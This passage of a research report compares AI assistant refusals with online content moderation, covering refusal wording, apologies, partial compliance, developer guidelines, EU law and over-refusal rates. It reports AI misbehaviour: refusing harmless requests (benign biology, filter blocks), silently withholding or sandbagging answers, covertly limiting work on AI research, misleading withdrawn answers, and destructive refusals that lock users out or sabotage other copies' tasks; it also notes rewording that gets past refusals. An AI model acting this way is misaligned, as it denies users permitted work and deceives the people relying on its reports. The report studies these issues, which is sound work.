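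Kireyev argues that companies can hardly run randomised trials of refusals, because they would have to answer risky requests on purpose. That objection doesn't apply to trials of how refusals are phrased, because everyone would get a refusal and the company would randomise only whether it included a reason or an alternative.

The trial would need to be large. Judging by the precision of the three-week trial, 6,700 refused users per style would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 percentage points in the share who return within a week. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 35,000 per style. A popular assistant could recruit that many quickly, and platforms such as Nextdoor have already run moderation trials of this size.

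## How assistants decline today, and which moderation act each form resembles

A trial of refusal wording would have to start from the wording assistants use now. Li and colleagues surveyed that wording by sending 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models from six families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. The requests covered 14 kinds of harm. About two-thirds came from an existing safety test and the rest from real conversations.

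The researchers had another model, GPT-5.5, code the 3,200 replies in three layers. The first layer recorded whether the reply delivered all, part or none of what the user wanted. For replies that delivered none, the second recorded the reason given, and the third recorded the manner, such as whether the reply apologised, criticised the request or offered something else. On a test set of 100 replies that two of the researchers had coded by hand, GPT-5.5 chose the same reason as they did in 72 of 77 refusals.

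The models complied at least partly with 21% of the requests and refused 77%. A safety filter blocked the remaining 2% and returned an error. The table describes the refusals.

| Feature | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Gives an ethical reason | 70% |
| Gives no reason | 23% |
| Cites the company's policy | 6% |
| Pleads a lack of ability | 1% |
| Declines openly | 90% |
| Offers other help | 55% |
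| Supplies other help in the same reply | 39% |
| Explains before declining | 3% |

Most of the refusals without a reason came from three older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave none in 68% and 77%. Among the other models, roughly 10% of refusals gave no reason. Direct refusals, the kind without a reason, did worst in the experiments but are uncommon in newer models, at least for requests as plainly harmful as these. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

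The figures for alternatives are less reliable than those for reasons. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human coders only 83% of the time on whether a refusal had supplied an alternative. The researchers also queried the models through an API, and consumer apps may add instructions that change the wording of refusals.

### Saving face

Li and colleagues interpret these refusals using the idea of "face", the good standing people want to keep with others, as in "losing face". Linguists distinguish the wish to be thought well of (positive face) from the wish to act without interference (negative face). A refusal threatens both because it turns down something the person wanted and stops them from getting it. The threat to negative face resembles the threat to freedom in reactance theory.

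People who refuse a friend usually try to soften the refusal. Someone who won't lend his car might say, "I'm sorry, I'd love to, but I need it on Saturday." The apology and excuse make him look a little less generous or free, but they spare the friend's feelings. The assistants did much less of this. None hedged, few explained before declining, and many described the request as wrong or recommended a morally better one. Li and colleagues conclude that assistants protect their own standing as moral authorities, to the user's detriment.

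That drawback is a prediction from theory, since the study didn't measure users' reactions and Chatbot Arena votes can't isolate the effect of moral wording.

Sympathetic wording can also imply an accusation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused a request about injuring someone with a knife, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. This reply falls under solidarity or empathy in the coding, but a novelist researching a fight scene might well find it more insulting than a bare refusal. Even for requests about suicide and self-harm, where the replies were most caring, about 40% of refusals described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people at risk of either.

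### The disappearing apology

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%. But Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model from 2025, still apologised in 61% of its refusals, and a smaller model in the same family did so in 14%.

Users may not have lost much. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed refusals to "unsafe" requests and found that chatbots tended to apologise first, then make the matter sound more serious by telling users what was "important" and "not appropriate". The apology does little to soften the lecture. Early Claude models fit this pattern better than GPT-4o, which mostly just apologised.

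Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, go further and argue that a chatbot's apology is empty, because a chatbot probably isn't the kind of agent that can express remorse or take responsibility. An empty apology could still make a refusal easier to take. Many people would find a recorded announcement of a train delay ruder without the "sorry", even though they don't think the recording feels remorse. None of the experiments on refusals isolated the effect of an apology, so we don't know how the largest recent change in the way these two companies' models decline affects users.

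Li and colleagues ask whether the companies dropped apologies on purpose. The evidence from OpenAI's published guidance is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid phrases such as "I regret to inform you", but several of the refusals it presented as good examples began with "Sorry".

### When the user declines the alternative

More than half of the refusals offered other help, but the user may not want it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in conversations about suicidal thoughts. The paper uses "therapeutic redirection" to mean recommending a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person. This differs from redirection as described elsewhere in this report, because the chatbots generally kept talking and had no request to refuse.

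In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each recommendation up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The chatbots made a recommendation in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply, and nearly always named a specific service.

The chatbots varied widely in how long they kept making a recommendation after the first "no thanks". Eight of the 17 stopped immediately in at least half of their conversations, but in 27% of all conversations the chatbot still made a recommendation after the tenth refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

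Reactance theory predicts that a tenth repetition would do more harm than good. However, giving up immediately is hard to defend when someone's life may be at risk, and the researchers say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. A third option is to ask what is stopping the person from getting help, but only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help did this. Asking lets the person explain and keeps the conversation on the subject, much like the clarifying question that one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees would have preferred to a refusal.

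The study had no human participants, so it can't show which approach works. It does show that 17 very different chatbots would have been rated nearly identical if only their first replies had been tested. Li and colleagues coded only the first reply.

### What developers ask their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The version of October 2025 had a section on refusing, with three instructions that bear on wording:

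- When part of an answer is off limits, the model should "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then help as far as it safely can.
- When the user openly states an illicit purpose, it should simply refuse.
- In every case, "responses should never be preachy".

OpenAI's examples allow a model to explain a refusal but not to preach. Asked for racist jokes, a model could reply that it doesn't write "content that insults people based on race or ethnicity" and offer other jokes. It should not say "I can't in good conscience condone racism" or remind the user to treat everyone with kindness, which would turn the explanation into moral instruction.

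This distinction matters for interpreting Li and colleagues' main result. They count a reason as ethical if it mentions that the request is harmful or illegal, which includes "I can't help with that, because someone could get hurt." A 70% share of ethical reasons therefore doesn't mean 70% of refusals are sermons. A model that has to explain briefly why it won't help with a violent crime can hardly avoid mentioning the harm.

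OpenAI calls the first of the three instructions "safe completion", and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking might be planning a celebration or building a bomb, and a model that can only answer fully or refuse will respond wrongly in one of those cases. Safe completion trains the model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training on refusals. When it changed the *Model Spec* to match, OpenAI said in its *Model Release Notes* that replies should become more "transparent" as well as more helpful.

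These instructions are no longer current as written. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update retires much of the detailed style guidance, and the 2025 section on refusing was one of the style rules. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that silently leaves something out seems to fall short of that. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), judges the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to refusals may remain even where the wording has changed.

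*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and the company also uses it in training. According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it thinks that unwise, but it should be open that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If it helps only in part, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It must avoid "deceptively sandbagging", which means giving a worse answer while implying that it can't do better.

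Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, assistants were normally supposed to give a reason for refusing. Anthropic requires Claude to say that it is refusing but makes the reason optional. In practice, Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave a moral reason when it refused Li and colleagues' requests.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, can't explain how assistants decline today, because it is still open for public comment and should guide the company's models from 2027. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is mainly about keeping humans in control of very capable AI.

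Models don't always behave as their developers ask. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's in 84% of cases on average and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's in 79%, though OpenAI's models did better at avoiding judgemental refusals. Those models are now old, and Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's refusals became more moralising between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, the opposite of what a rule against preaching should produce. This is probably because GPT-4o rarely gave any reasons for refusing, moral or otherwise.

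### Matching refusals with moderation

Some researchers already treat refusals as a kind of moderation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracks refusals across more than 400 social issues, on the grounds that companies set the rules privately and change them often. Open refusals are the easiest to match to a moderation act. A direct refusal resembles a bare deletion notice, and an explained refusal resembles a deletion with an explanation. The table covers the less obvious cases.

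| What happens | Closest moderation act | Whether the user can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the reply and returns an error | Deletion without an explanation | Yes, but perhaps not why |
| The service puts a notice on the user's request | Flag | Yes |
| The service withdraws an answer that has already appeared | Delayed removal | Yes, if they were reading |
| The assistant leaves things out without saying so | Hiding | Often not |
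| The service passes the request to a different model without saying so | Hiding | Often not |

**Blocked by a filter.** The errors in Li and colleagues' study, which made up 2% of the 3,200 replies (roughly 60), are an example of this form. The researchers call them "maximally bare" refusals because the model never replies. The error indicated that a safety filter was responsible, but it went to the researchers' software. What an ordinary user would see depends on the app, and a message such as "Something went wrong" would leave them thinking that the service was down. Reddit authors whose posts moderators delete without notice often don't realise it, whereas a user whose request fails knows at once that there is no answer but may retry several times before suspecting a rule.

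**A notice on the request.** In November 2026, OpenAI added warnings and temporary pauses in access to ChatGPT as part of its work against the sexual exploitation of children, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*. Because only the user sees the message, it is closer to a moderation warning than to a flag, which informs other readers on a forum. The pause in access is closer to the temporary bans on Zhihu. Twitter's prompt before an offensive reply is probably the better comparison, except that people could dismiss the prompt and post anyway.

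**A withdrawn answer.** In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reported that it would begin to answer a politically sensitive question, then replace the text with a message that the subject was beyond its scope. Users could see that the answer had been removed, but the explanation was misleading because it implied that the chatbot was unable to answer a question it had just begun to answer.

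Reactance theory predicts anger more clearly for a withdrawn answer than for any other form in the table, because the user briefly has what they asked for and then loses it. A service can avoid this by checking the whole answer before showing any of it, but the user then waits longer. Nobody appears to have compared how users react to a withdrawn answer and to a longer wait.

**A silent switch of model.** In October 2025, OpenAI described how ChatGPT switches models when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. If the user has selected GPT-5 Auto, which picks a model automatically, or a model that doesn't reason at length before answering, ChatGPT passes the conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI had updated to respond better to people in distress. ChatGPT tells users which model is active "when asked", so those who don't ask may never find out about the switch, although the release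 notes make the practice public.

OpenAI doesn't present this as a switch to a weaker model, so it isn't a disguised refusal. The company has also documented switches to smaller models, but those are triggered by heavy use. In March 2026, it said that paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking would fall back to GPT-5.4 mini after reaching their limit. Its coding tool Codex instead offers users the choice of a smaller model as they approach the limit. Companies can evidently tell people about a switch, and one that moved risky requests to a weaker model could do the same.

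Silent omission, where an assistant partly complies without saying what it left out, is the form of refusal closest to hiding a comment. Facebook didn't tell authors when it hid their comments, and their later behaviour hardly changed. Someone who gets a deliberately vague answer is in a similar position, because they see no decision to resent or learn from.

Assistants seem to decline harmful requests without saying so fairly rarely. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues coded, 90% were open, so at most 10% could have been silent, and that 10% includes replies expressing reluctance, which give the user a signal. A further 4% of all replies delivered part of what the user wanted, and some of those may have dropped the rest without comment. Nobody has measured how often assistants silently decline borderline or harmless requests, where it would be harder to spot.

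OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* approves of a reply that changes the task without saying so. In its example, a user asks for help writing content that makes a competitor look bad. The assistant offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product instead and asks what they are. OpenAI marks the open refusal "Sorry, I can't help with spreading negative or false information" as a mistake because it assumes that the user wanted to lie. Users can still easily notice the change, because an offer to praise one product is plainly different from an attack on another.

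### Whether partial compliance is honest

Participants liked partial compliance best of the refusal styles Zheng and colleagues tested, but they didn't know the assistant was withholding anything. The argument over whether assistants should use partial compliance depends on how much that lack of awareness matters.

There is a reasonable case for giving a general answer without saying that something has been left out. Many people who ask a risky-sounding question have an innocent purpose, and an open refusal implies that they are under suspicion. A general answer avoids this and may be all they needed. A shop assistant who is asked which fireworks make the loudest bang might do the same, talking about displays in general without saying that he is leaving out the dangerous part.

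Silence also reveals less to someone who means harm. In the conversations Kireyev studied, users tried to trick or pressure the assistant in about a fifth of their non-empty replies to refusals. A person who doesn't know that the assistant has withheld something has less reason to try this. On Reddit, some people apparently used the messages about forbidden words to work out how to get around the rule.

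The problem with giving a vague answer instead of openly declining is easiest to see when the question is specific. Suppose a nurse asks at what dose a common medicine becomes dangerous, and the assistant replies that doses vary and that patients should follow the label. The reply wastes her time, and she may wrongly conclude that no clear figure exists or that the assistant doesn't know it. If the assistant had said it was leaving the figure out, she could have explained that she was a nurse or looked the figure up in a reference book.

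It also makes over-refusals harder to correct. People who know an assistant has refused them can object, rephrase or complain, and the developer can learn from it. If they think the answer was just poor, any complaint will be about quality, and the developer may not notice that a safety rule caused the problem. The high ratings could also hide it, because a company that measured satisfaction would find satisfied users and no refusals.

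Regular users may also notice concealed refusals, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did, and come to doubt everything else the assistant writes, whereas an open refusal affects one answer. Nobody has measured how common this loss of trust is.

Under Anthropic's rule, an unannounced omission is deceptive only when the assistant implies that it is doing its best, and whether it implies that depends on the question. A general answer to "How do vaccines work?" implies nothing false, because every answer to that question leaves most of the subject out. In OpenAI's competitor example, the user can see the substitution and reject it, but the nurse can't, so she is misled. Partial compliance is deliberately vague by definition, so most of it resembles the nurse's case.

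Open partial help avoids most of these difficulties. The assistant gives the same general information but adds a sentence such as "I've left out the exact doses," which it can do without accusing anyone. Anthropic distinguishes between admitting a limit and giving the reason for it, and this addresses much of the worry about misuse, because the user learns that something is missing but not which word or suspicion triggered the omission. The protection is incomplete, since a determined person still learns that there is something to try for. For the most dangerous subjects, though, an assistant's safety can't depend on people failing to notice that it has a limit.

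It is unclear how popular partial compliance would remain if the assistant added a sentence saying what it had left out. Participants seemed to like partial compliance because they felt they had received an answer, and the information would be the same, which suggests most of the benefit would remain. But they may have felt that way only because nothing told them otherwise, and "I've left out the exact doses" draws attention to the gap. The lower ratings for redirection don't settle the question, because those replies offered something different from what the participant had asked for.

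A simple experiment would test whether people prefer not to be told what is missing. Half of the participants would get a general answer, and the other half would get the same answer with an admission that something was left out. Some in each group would then see a fuller answer from another assistant, and everyone would rate their trust in the first assistant. Silent omission might earn more trust than the admission among participants who see only the first answer, but less among those who also see the fuller one. Until someone runs this experiment, the preference for partial compliance is evidence that people like getting useful information, but only weak evidence that they like not being told what is missing.

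## Where the comparison between moderation and refusal fails

Anyone who takes advice on refusals from content moderation relies, openly or not, on an argument with four premises:

1. Deletions and refusals both stop people from getting something they want.
2. Stopping people arouses reactance.
3. The wording of the message makes the reactance stronger or weaker.
4. Reactance makes people trust a service less and use it less.

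If all four are true, wording that keeps forum members calm should also keep an assistant's users calm. The man who posted a verse insulting his neighbour and the man who asked an assistant to write one wanted almost the same thing, so comparing them is a good test.

### Testing the premises on the two verses

When a forum removes a poster's verse, the poster loses both the verse and its readers. An assistant that refuses to write a verse takes nothing from the user, who can still write one himself. The best objection is that someone who can't rhyme has no practical way to get a verse without help, and reactance theory counts anything that makes an act harder as a threat to freedom. The first premise therefore holds, but the user faces an obstacle rather than a loss.

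Reactance also requires the person to have believed he had the freedom, as the poster did. The asker may never have expected an assistant to insult his neighbour, in which case a refusal would only mildly disappoint him. But people form expectations through use. If the assistant wrote a rude limerick about his brother-in-law last week, he has some reason to expect this verse too. The second premise is probably true of some refusals and false of others. It is also uncertain for moderation, since researchers found defiance only with Wikipedia's bots and Zhihu's bans, and not after Facebook deleted comments or strangers reported tweets.

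The third premise has decent support, but only from experiments with advice that people could ignore. Those experiments may resemble refusals more than deletions, because a person who is refused can still write the verse. However, no published experiment appears to have measured how threatened people feel when refusals are worded differently.

The last premise is the weakest. People whose comments Facebook deleted were commenting normally within a month, and in the German experiment on sexist comments, deletion made the moderators seem less fair but didn't reduce people's trust in them. These were single events, and repeated refusals may have effects that a single one doesn't, though nobody has shown this.

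Even if every premise were true, the argument would support only a small effect. The meta-analysis of persuasive messages put the correlation between forceful wording and reactance at 0.20. Suppose, with invented figures, that reactance correlates at −0.20 with trust, and trust at 0.30 with coming back. If wording acts only through this chain, its correlation with return use is

0.20 × (−0.20) × 0.30 = −0.012.

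A study would need about 55,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. Wording could still matter a good deal in other ways, for instance if the refusal includes what the assistant would write instead. But reactance wouldn't be the reason, and applying the moderation findings to refusals would need some other justification.

### A finished verse and an unwritten one

On Reddit, people who had spent longer on a post minded its deletion more, but a person making a request to an AI assistant has typed only one sentence. Other things being equal, a refusal should therefore upset people less than studies of deletion suggest.

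In another respect, the asker is worse off. A poster whose verse is removed still knows it and can share it elsewhere, while an asker who is refused never gets a verse. The asker has lost less but still lacks what he came for, so an alternative may be more useful to him than to the poster.

The difference in effort between writing a post and making a request shrinks as assistants take on longer jobs. Someone who has spent an hour feeding an assistant drafts and corrections has work at stake when it stops. An assistant that acts on the user's computer can also do damage by refusing. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) lists several cases, including an AI locking someone out of their own system and an AI writing notes to stop other copies of itself from finishing the task. For the user, refusals like these are closer to having a post deleted than to having a request declined.

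### Nobody else is reading

Much of the moderation evidence, including that from short Facebook threads and Reddit's public explanations, concerns effects on onlookers. Those effects can't occur when only the asker sees the refusal.

The survey experiments on deletion have the same problem, because most of their participants judged someone else's post. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) distinguish three groups affected by the reporting of a post, namely its author, the person who reports it, and the bystanders who see it and do nothing. A refusal has no equivalent of the reporter or the bystanders. The request may still affect someone else, such as a neighbour, but that person doesn't know about it and can't complain.

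Some reasons are also less convincing when the request is private. When a moderator removes a verse because it "insults a real person", the town has already read it, so the moderator is describing what the poster did. An assistant that gives the same reason for refusing to write the verse is predicting an insult, since the asker may only want to read the lines to his wife and throw them away.

Other people sometimes see a refusal, such as when a user posts a screenshot of it. Refusals can also affect public debate if an assistant declines the same subject for everyone who asks. Dai and colleagues asked assistants to repeat neutral Wikipedia text and found that GPT-4.1 refused Israel-related text substantially more often in August 2025. OpenAI had not announced this change, and an individual user would have seen only one puzzling refusal.

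### Keeping the rules and getting the job done

Moderation succeeds if a forum poster stops publishing insults, even if he never resolves the dispute behind them. But someone who asks an AI assistant for help is trying to get something done. A refusal that leaves him with nothing he can use has failed him, even if it was justified and he accepted it politely.

This changes what a second attempt means. The poster who puts the verse back up is breaking the rule again, while the asker who tries again may be doing the same or may be asking for something the assistant would provide, such as a comic verse about hedges. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found that rewriting refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic removed the refusal in 263 of 265 cases. An explanation won't satisfy everyone, but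 many people who give up after a refusal could evidently have had some help.

Telling people what the problem was can therefore weaken a removal notice but improve a refusal. It apparently helped some Reddit users get past Post Guidance, and after a refusal it helps people adjust their request. That is a reason to say less to someone planning harm, but it is also the quickest way for a birthday guest who wants a rude toast about himself to get an answer.

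### The moderator as referee

Procedural justice theory suits content moderation because a moderator mediates between users, and the theory describes how people judge an authority that has to treat several parties evenly. Someone making a request to an AI assistant deals only with the assistant. There is no opposing party in the conversation, and the user can't see what the assistant wrote for other people, so he has little basis for judging whether it treats everyone alike.

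A user refused by an AI assistant has a better chance to object than one whose post is removed. Shim and Jhaver randomly gave 2,936 Americans one of 54 versions of a form for reporting a post, and people felt they had more of a say when the form included a box for their own words. Every chat window has such a box, and the reply comes in seconds. But the assistant that refused is also the one that answers the objection. If it repeats its first sentence, the chance to object may only add to the user's annoyance. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because its participants were reporting posts and rated only the form.

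The difference in roles matters most for threats. Moderators often write things like "If you do this again, we may suspend your account," but this would be strange from an assistant that was helping with a wedding speech a minute earlier. According to hadad, an assistant should stop and say so, and any ban should be the company's decision, because an assistant that acts against its user makes the two adversaries. This argument has no data behind it, but it is a good reason to keep warnings about penalties out of the assistant's own replies.

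### What it costs to leave

Leaving an AI assistant is easier than leaving a town's online forum, because a user can paste a refused request into another assistant without losing touch with the town. People who kept commenting on Facebook after a deletion may have stayed because their friends were there, and an AI assistant doesn't give users that reason to stay after a refusal.

How many people have a second assistant available depends on what counts as using one. In February 2026, about half of American adults said they ever use AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The shares for individual products were 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026). These add up to 116%,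 more than twice the share who use any chatbot, so the average user has tried at least two.

Most people, however, regularly use only one chatbot app. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted only apps that Americans opened at least five times in a month, and found that 86% of users had one such app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% had two, and 3% had three or more. The figures cover phone apps, so someone who uses ChatGPT on the phone and Copilot at work probably counts as having one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, a survey report, describes people choosing different assistants for different tasks, which is compatible with Apptopia's figures if they use the second assistant only occasionally.

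Apptopia also measured what happens when users of one app download another. In three of the four pairings it examined, people kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. These are averages per daily user, so they exclude anyone who stopped opening the old app. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* puts Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using an app over a period, at 36%, tied with Grok for second-lowest among the apps compared. None of these figures show why people left.

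Assistants are becoming harder to leave. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026), a technology reviewer, writes that he considered moving to Gemini because it was better value, but hesitated because Claude was better at remembering long threads. He then soured on Claude because it kept suspecting him of asking about more nefarious things than he was. His case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a history of past conversations can keep people with an assistant, a little as friends keep them on a social network.

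After one refusal, a user who wanted help with a verse will most likely take it to another assistant and return to the first the next morning. A company that counts returning users would therefore see nothing wrong.

### People who did nothing wrong

Moderators make mistakes, and 60% of the Reddit users in the 2019 survey disagreed that the deletion of their post was fair. But most of the moderation studies are about how to improve the behaviour of people who broke a rule. When an assistant refuses a harmless request, the person who made it has no behaviour to improve.

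The number of such people depends on the subject and the assistant. Anthropic tests its models with requests that are appropriate to answer but touch on sensitive subjects, and published the latest results in its September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1. *HealMed* (2026) is a set of medical questions in nine languages. Jordan ran several older tests of over-refusal, which current models almost never fail, and a harder one, OR-Bench-Hard. *RefusalBench* (2026) consists of prompts about biological research, some benign and some borderline or worse.

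| Harmless requests | Source | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | *HealMed* | GPT-5.4: 0.06%; GPT-4o: 0.44% |
| Sensitive topics, in Anthropic's consumer app | Anthropic | Fable 5.1: 0.34%; Sonnet 5: 1.54% |
| Wikipedia text on social issues | Dai and colleagues | 1.2 to 3.9%, depending on the system |
| Prompts chosen because they look harmful | Jordan | Opus 5: 6.2%, plus 17.4% that a filter blocked |
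| Benign biology research | *RefusalBench* | Opus 4.7: 91.7% |

The last figure is based on only 12 prompts, each tried five times. Across all the *RefusalBench* prompts, benign or not, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. A biologist whom one assistant is almost certain to refuse could switch to another that is almost certain to answer, while someone whose post is deleted rarely has a comparable alternative.

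Low averages can also hide the effect of separate filters that check traffic around the model. Anthropic measured the rates in the table without these filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when outside testers tried Claude Fable 5 with its filters on, one firm recorded a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Another found that the filters handed roughly 8% of a broad set of tasks to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover. These figures are consistent if the filters hardly affect most people but constantly interrupt a few professions. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

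Even if an assistant rarely refuses harmless requests, they can make up most of its refusals. Suppose it declines 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, as Fable 5.1 does, and practically all harmful ones. If one sensitive request in 20 is harmful, about 6% of the refusals go to harmless requests. If only one in 300 is harmful, about half do. Nobody outside the companies knows what proportion of sensitive requests are harmful, and filters would raise the share of refusals that go to harmless ones.

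This matters for wording because blameless people seem to take a refusal hardest, judging by the Reddit survey and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Deterring them would be harmful, even though deterrence was the main benefit of deletion on Facebook. If a nurse learns not to ask about overdoses, the only improvement is that she causes fewer refusals.

### Reasons and appeals in European law

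The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, generally requires a platform to tell users why it removed or hid their posts, however busy its moderators are. It also gives those users a way to complain.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. For ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

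None of those duties entitles the asker to a reason for the refusal. The rules on explaining removals cover material that users have put on a service, and the only thing he has put there is a request, which isn't removed. Writing a verse isn't a search either. A user whose ChatGPT account was suspended would have a stronger claim to an explanation. Regulators could still read the Act more broadly, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission to answer many of the questions the designation raises through its supervision. For now, nothing in the Act clearly gives users a right to reasons or an appeal when an assistant refuses.

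Users rely instead on the companies' own policies and public pressure. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Claude Fable 5 that the model would do worse work on requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) then reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it had dropped the covert limits. "We made the wrong tradeoff," Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company kept the restriction but made it visible. Willison welcomed the change and added that it would be much better to stop refusing such requests altogether.

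The affair is also the closest thing to a test of how people react when they discover a hidden refusal. Unlike the people whose comments Facebook hid, Claude's users found out, because Anthropic had written the policy down, and they were furious. They were unusually expert and vocal, so ordinary users could react more mildly. An outcry also works only against a policy that angers many people at once. It does little for a man who is refused help with one verse and can only try again.

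### Which moderation findings carry over

The next table sorts the main findings by how well they stand up to these differences.

| Finding about moderation | For refusals | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reason helps people who can't guess what they did wrong | Survives | A puzzled asker is in the same position, and reasons improved ratings of refusals too |
| People who expected the decision mind it less | Survives | People with a malicious motive reacted less badly to refusals |
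| Repeating the same message weakens it | Survives, with less certainty | Reasons helped less when refusals were frequent, but frequency and repetition changed together |
| One deletion seldom drives people away for long | Weakens | The asker leaves no friends behind |
| Deletion with a warning reduces later violations | Weakens | Many people who get a refusal broke no rule, and the others can go to another assistant |
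| Public objections and explanations influence onlookers | Mostly disappears | Usually nobody else sees the refusal |
| Fewer repeat attempts are a good sign | Reverses for harmless requests | Trying again is how people with a legitimate need get help |

The moderation findings that still apply to refusals all concern what people know and expect. The others, which weaken or reverse, depend on an audience, on people having no alternative, or on the person being in the wrong. Reactance isn't needed to explain the findings that still apply. A reason helps a puzzled person because it gives him information, whether or not he feels his freedom is threatened.

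### Counting what people do and asking what they think

The two bodies of research would be hard to compare even if deletion and refusal were identical, because they measure different things. Moderation researchers mostly count what people do in the days or weeks after a deletion, while refusal researchers mostly ask people for ratings, usually within a minute of the refusal. Dai and colleagues note that evaluations of refusals have focused on user studies.

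Suppose a forum rewrites its removal notice, and the average offender posts 0.38 insults in the next month instead of 0.40. An AI company rewrites its refusal, and the average satisfaction score rises from 2.1 to 2.8. The company's larger change doesn't show that its rewrite worked better, because the forum measured a month of conduct and the company measured a passing feeling. Expressing both changes in standard deviations would put them on one scale, but they would still measure different things.

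Researchers who measure both ratings and behavior usually find a larger effect on ratings. Explanations on Reddit were associated with higher fairness ratings but less posting, and the friendlier chatbot got people to reflect without measurably changing their comments. PYMNTS reports the same gap in consumer research, where the assistant people say they prefer doesn't match their behavior.

It is therefore fairer to compare ratings with ratings and behaviour with behaviour than to conclude from the published effects that wording matters more for refusals than for deletions. Giving a reason improved ratings more for refusals of innocent-looking questions than for deletions of obviously offensive posts, as one would expect if reasons matter most when people can't guess them. The closest behavioural figures to compare with Facebook's come from Kireyev's conversations and the 36 students' logs,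 but they are too limited to show whether a refusal drives people away more or less than a deletion does.

Moderation studies and refusal experiments also differ in whose reactions they record. Counts of later violations leave out users who quit the forum in anger, which makes moderation look more effective than it is. Paid participants in a refusal experiment would lose their fee if they quit, so they stay and rate how annoyed they are, even if at home they would have shrugged and reworded the question. Their ratings therefore probably make refusals look more damaging than they are.
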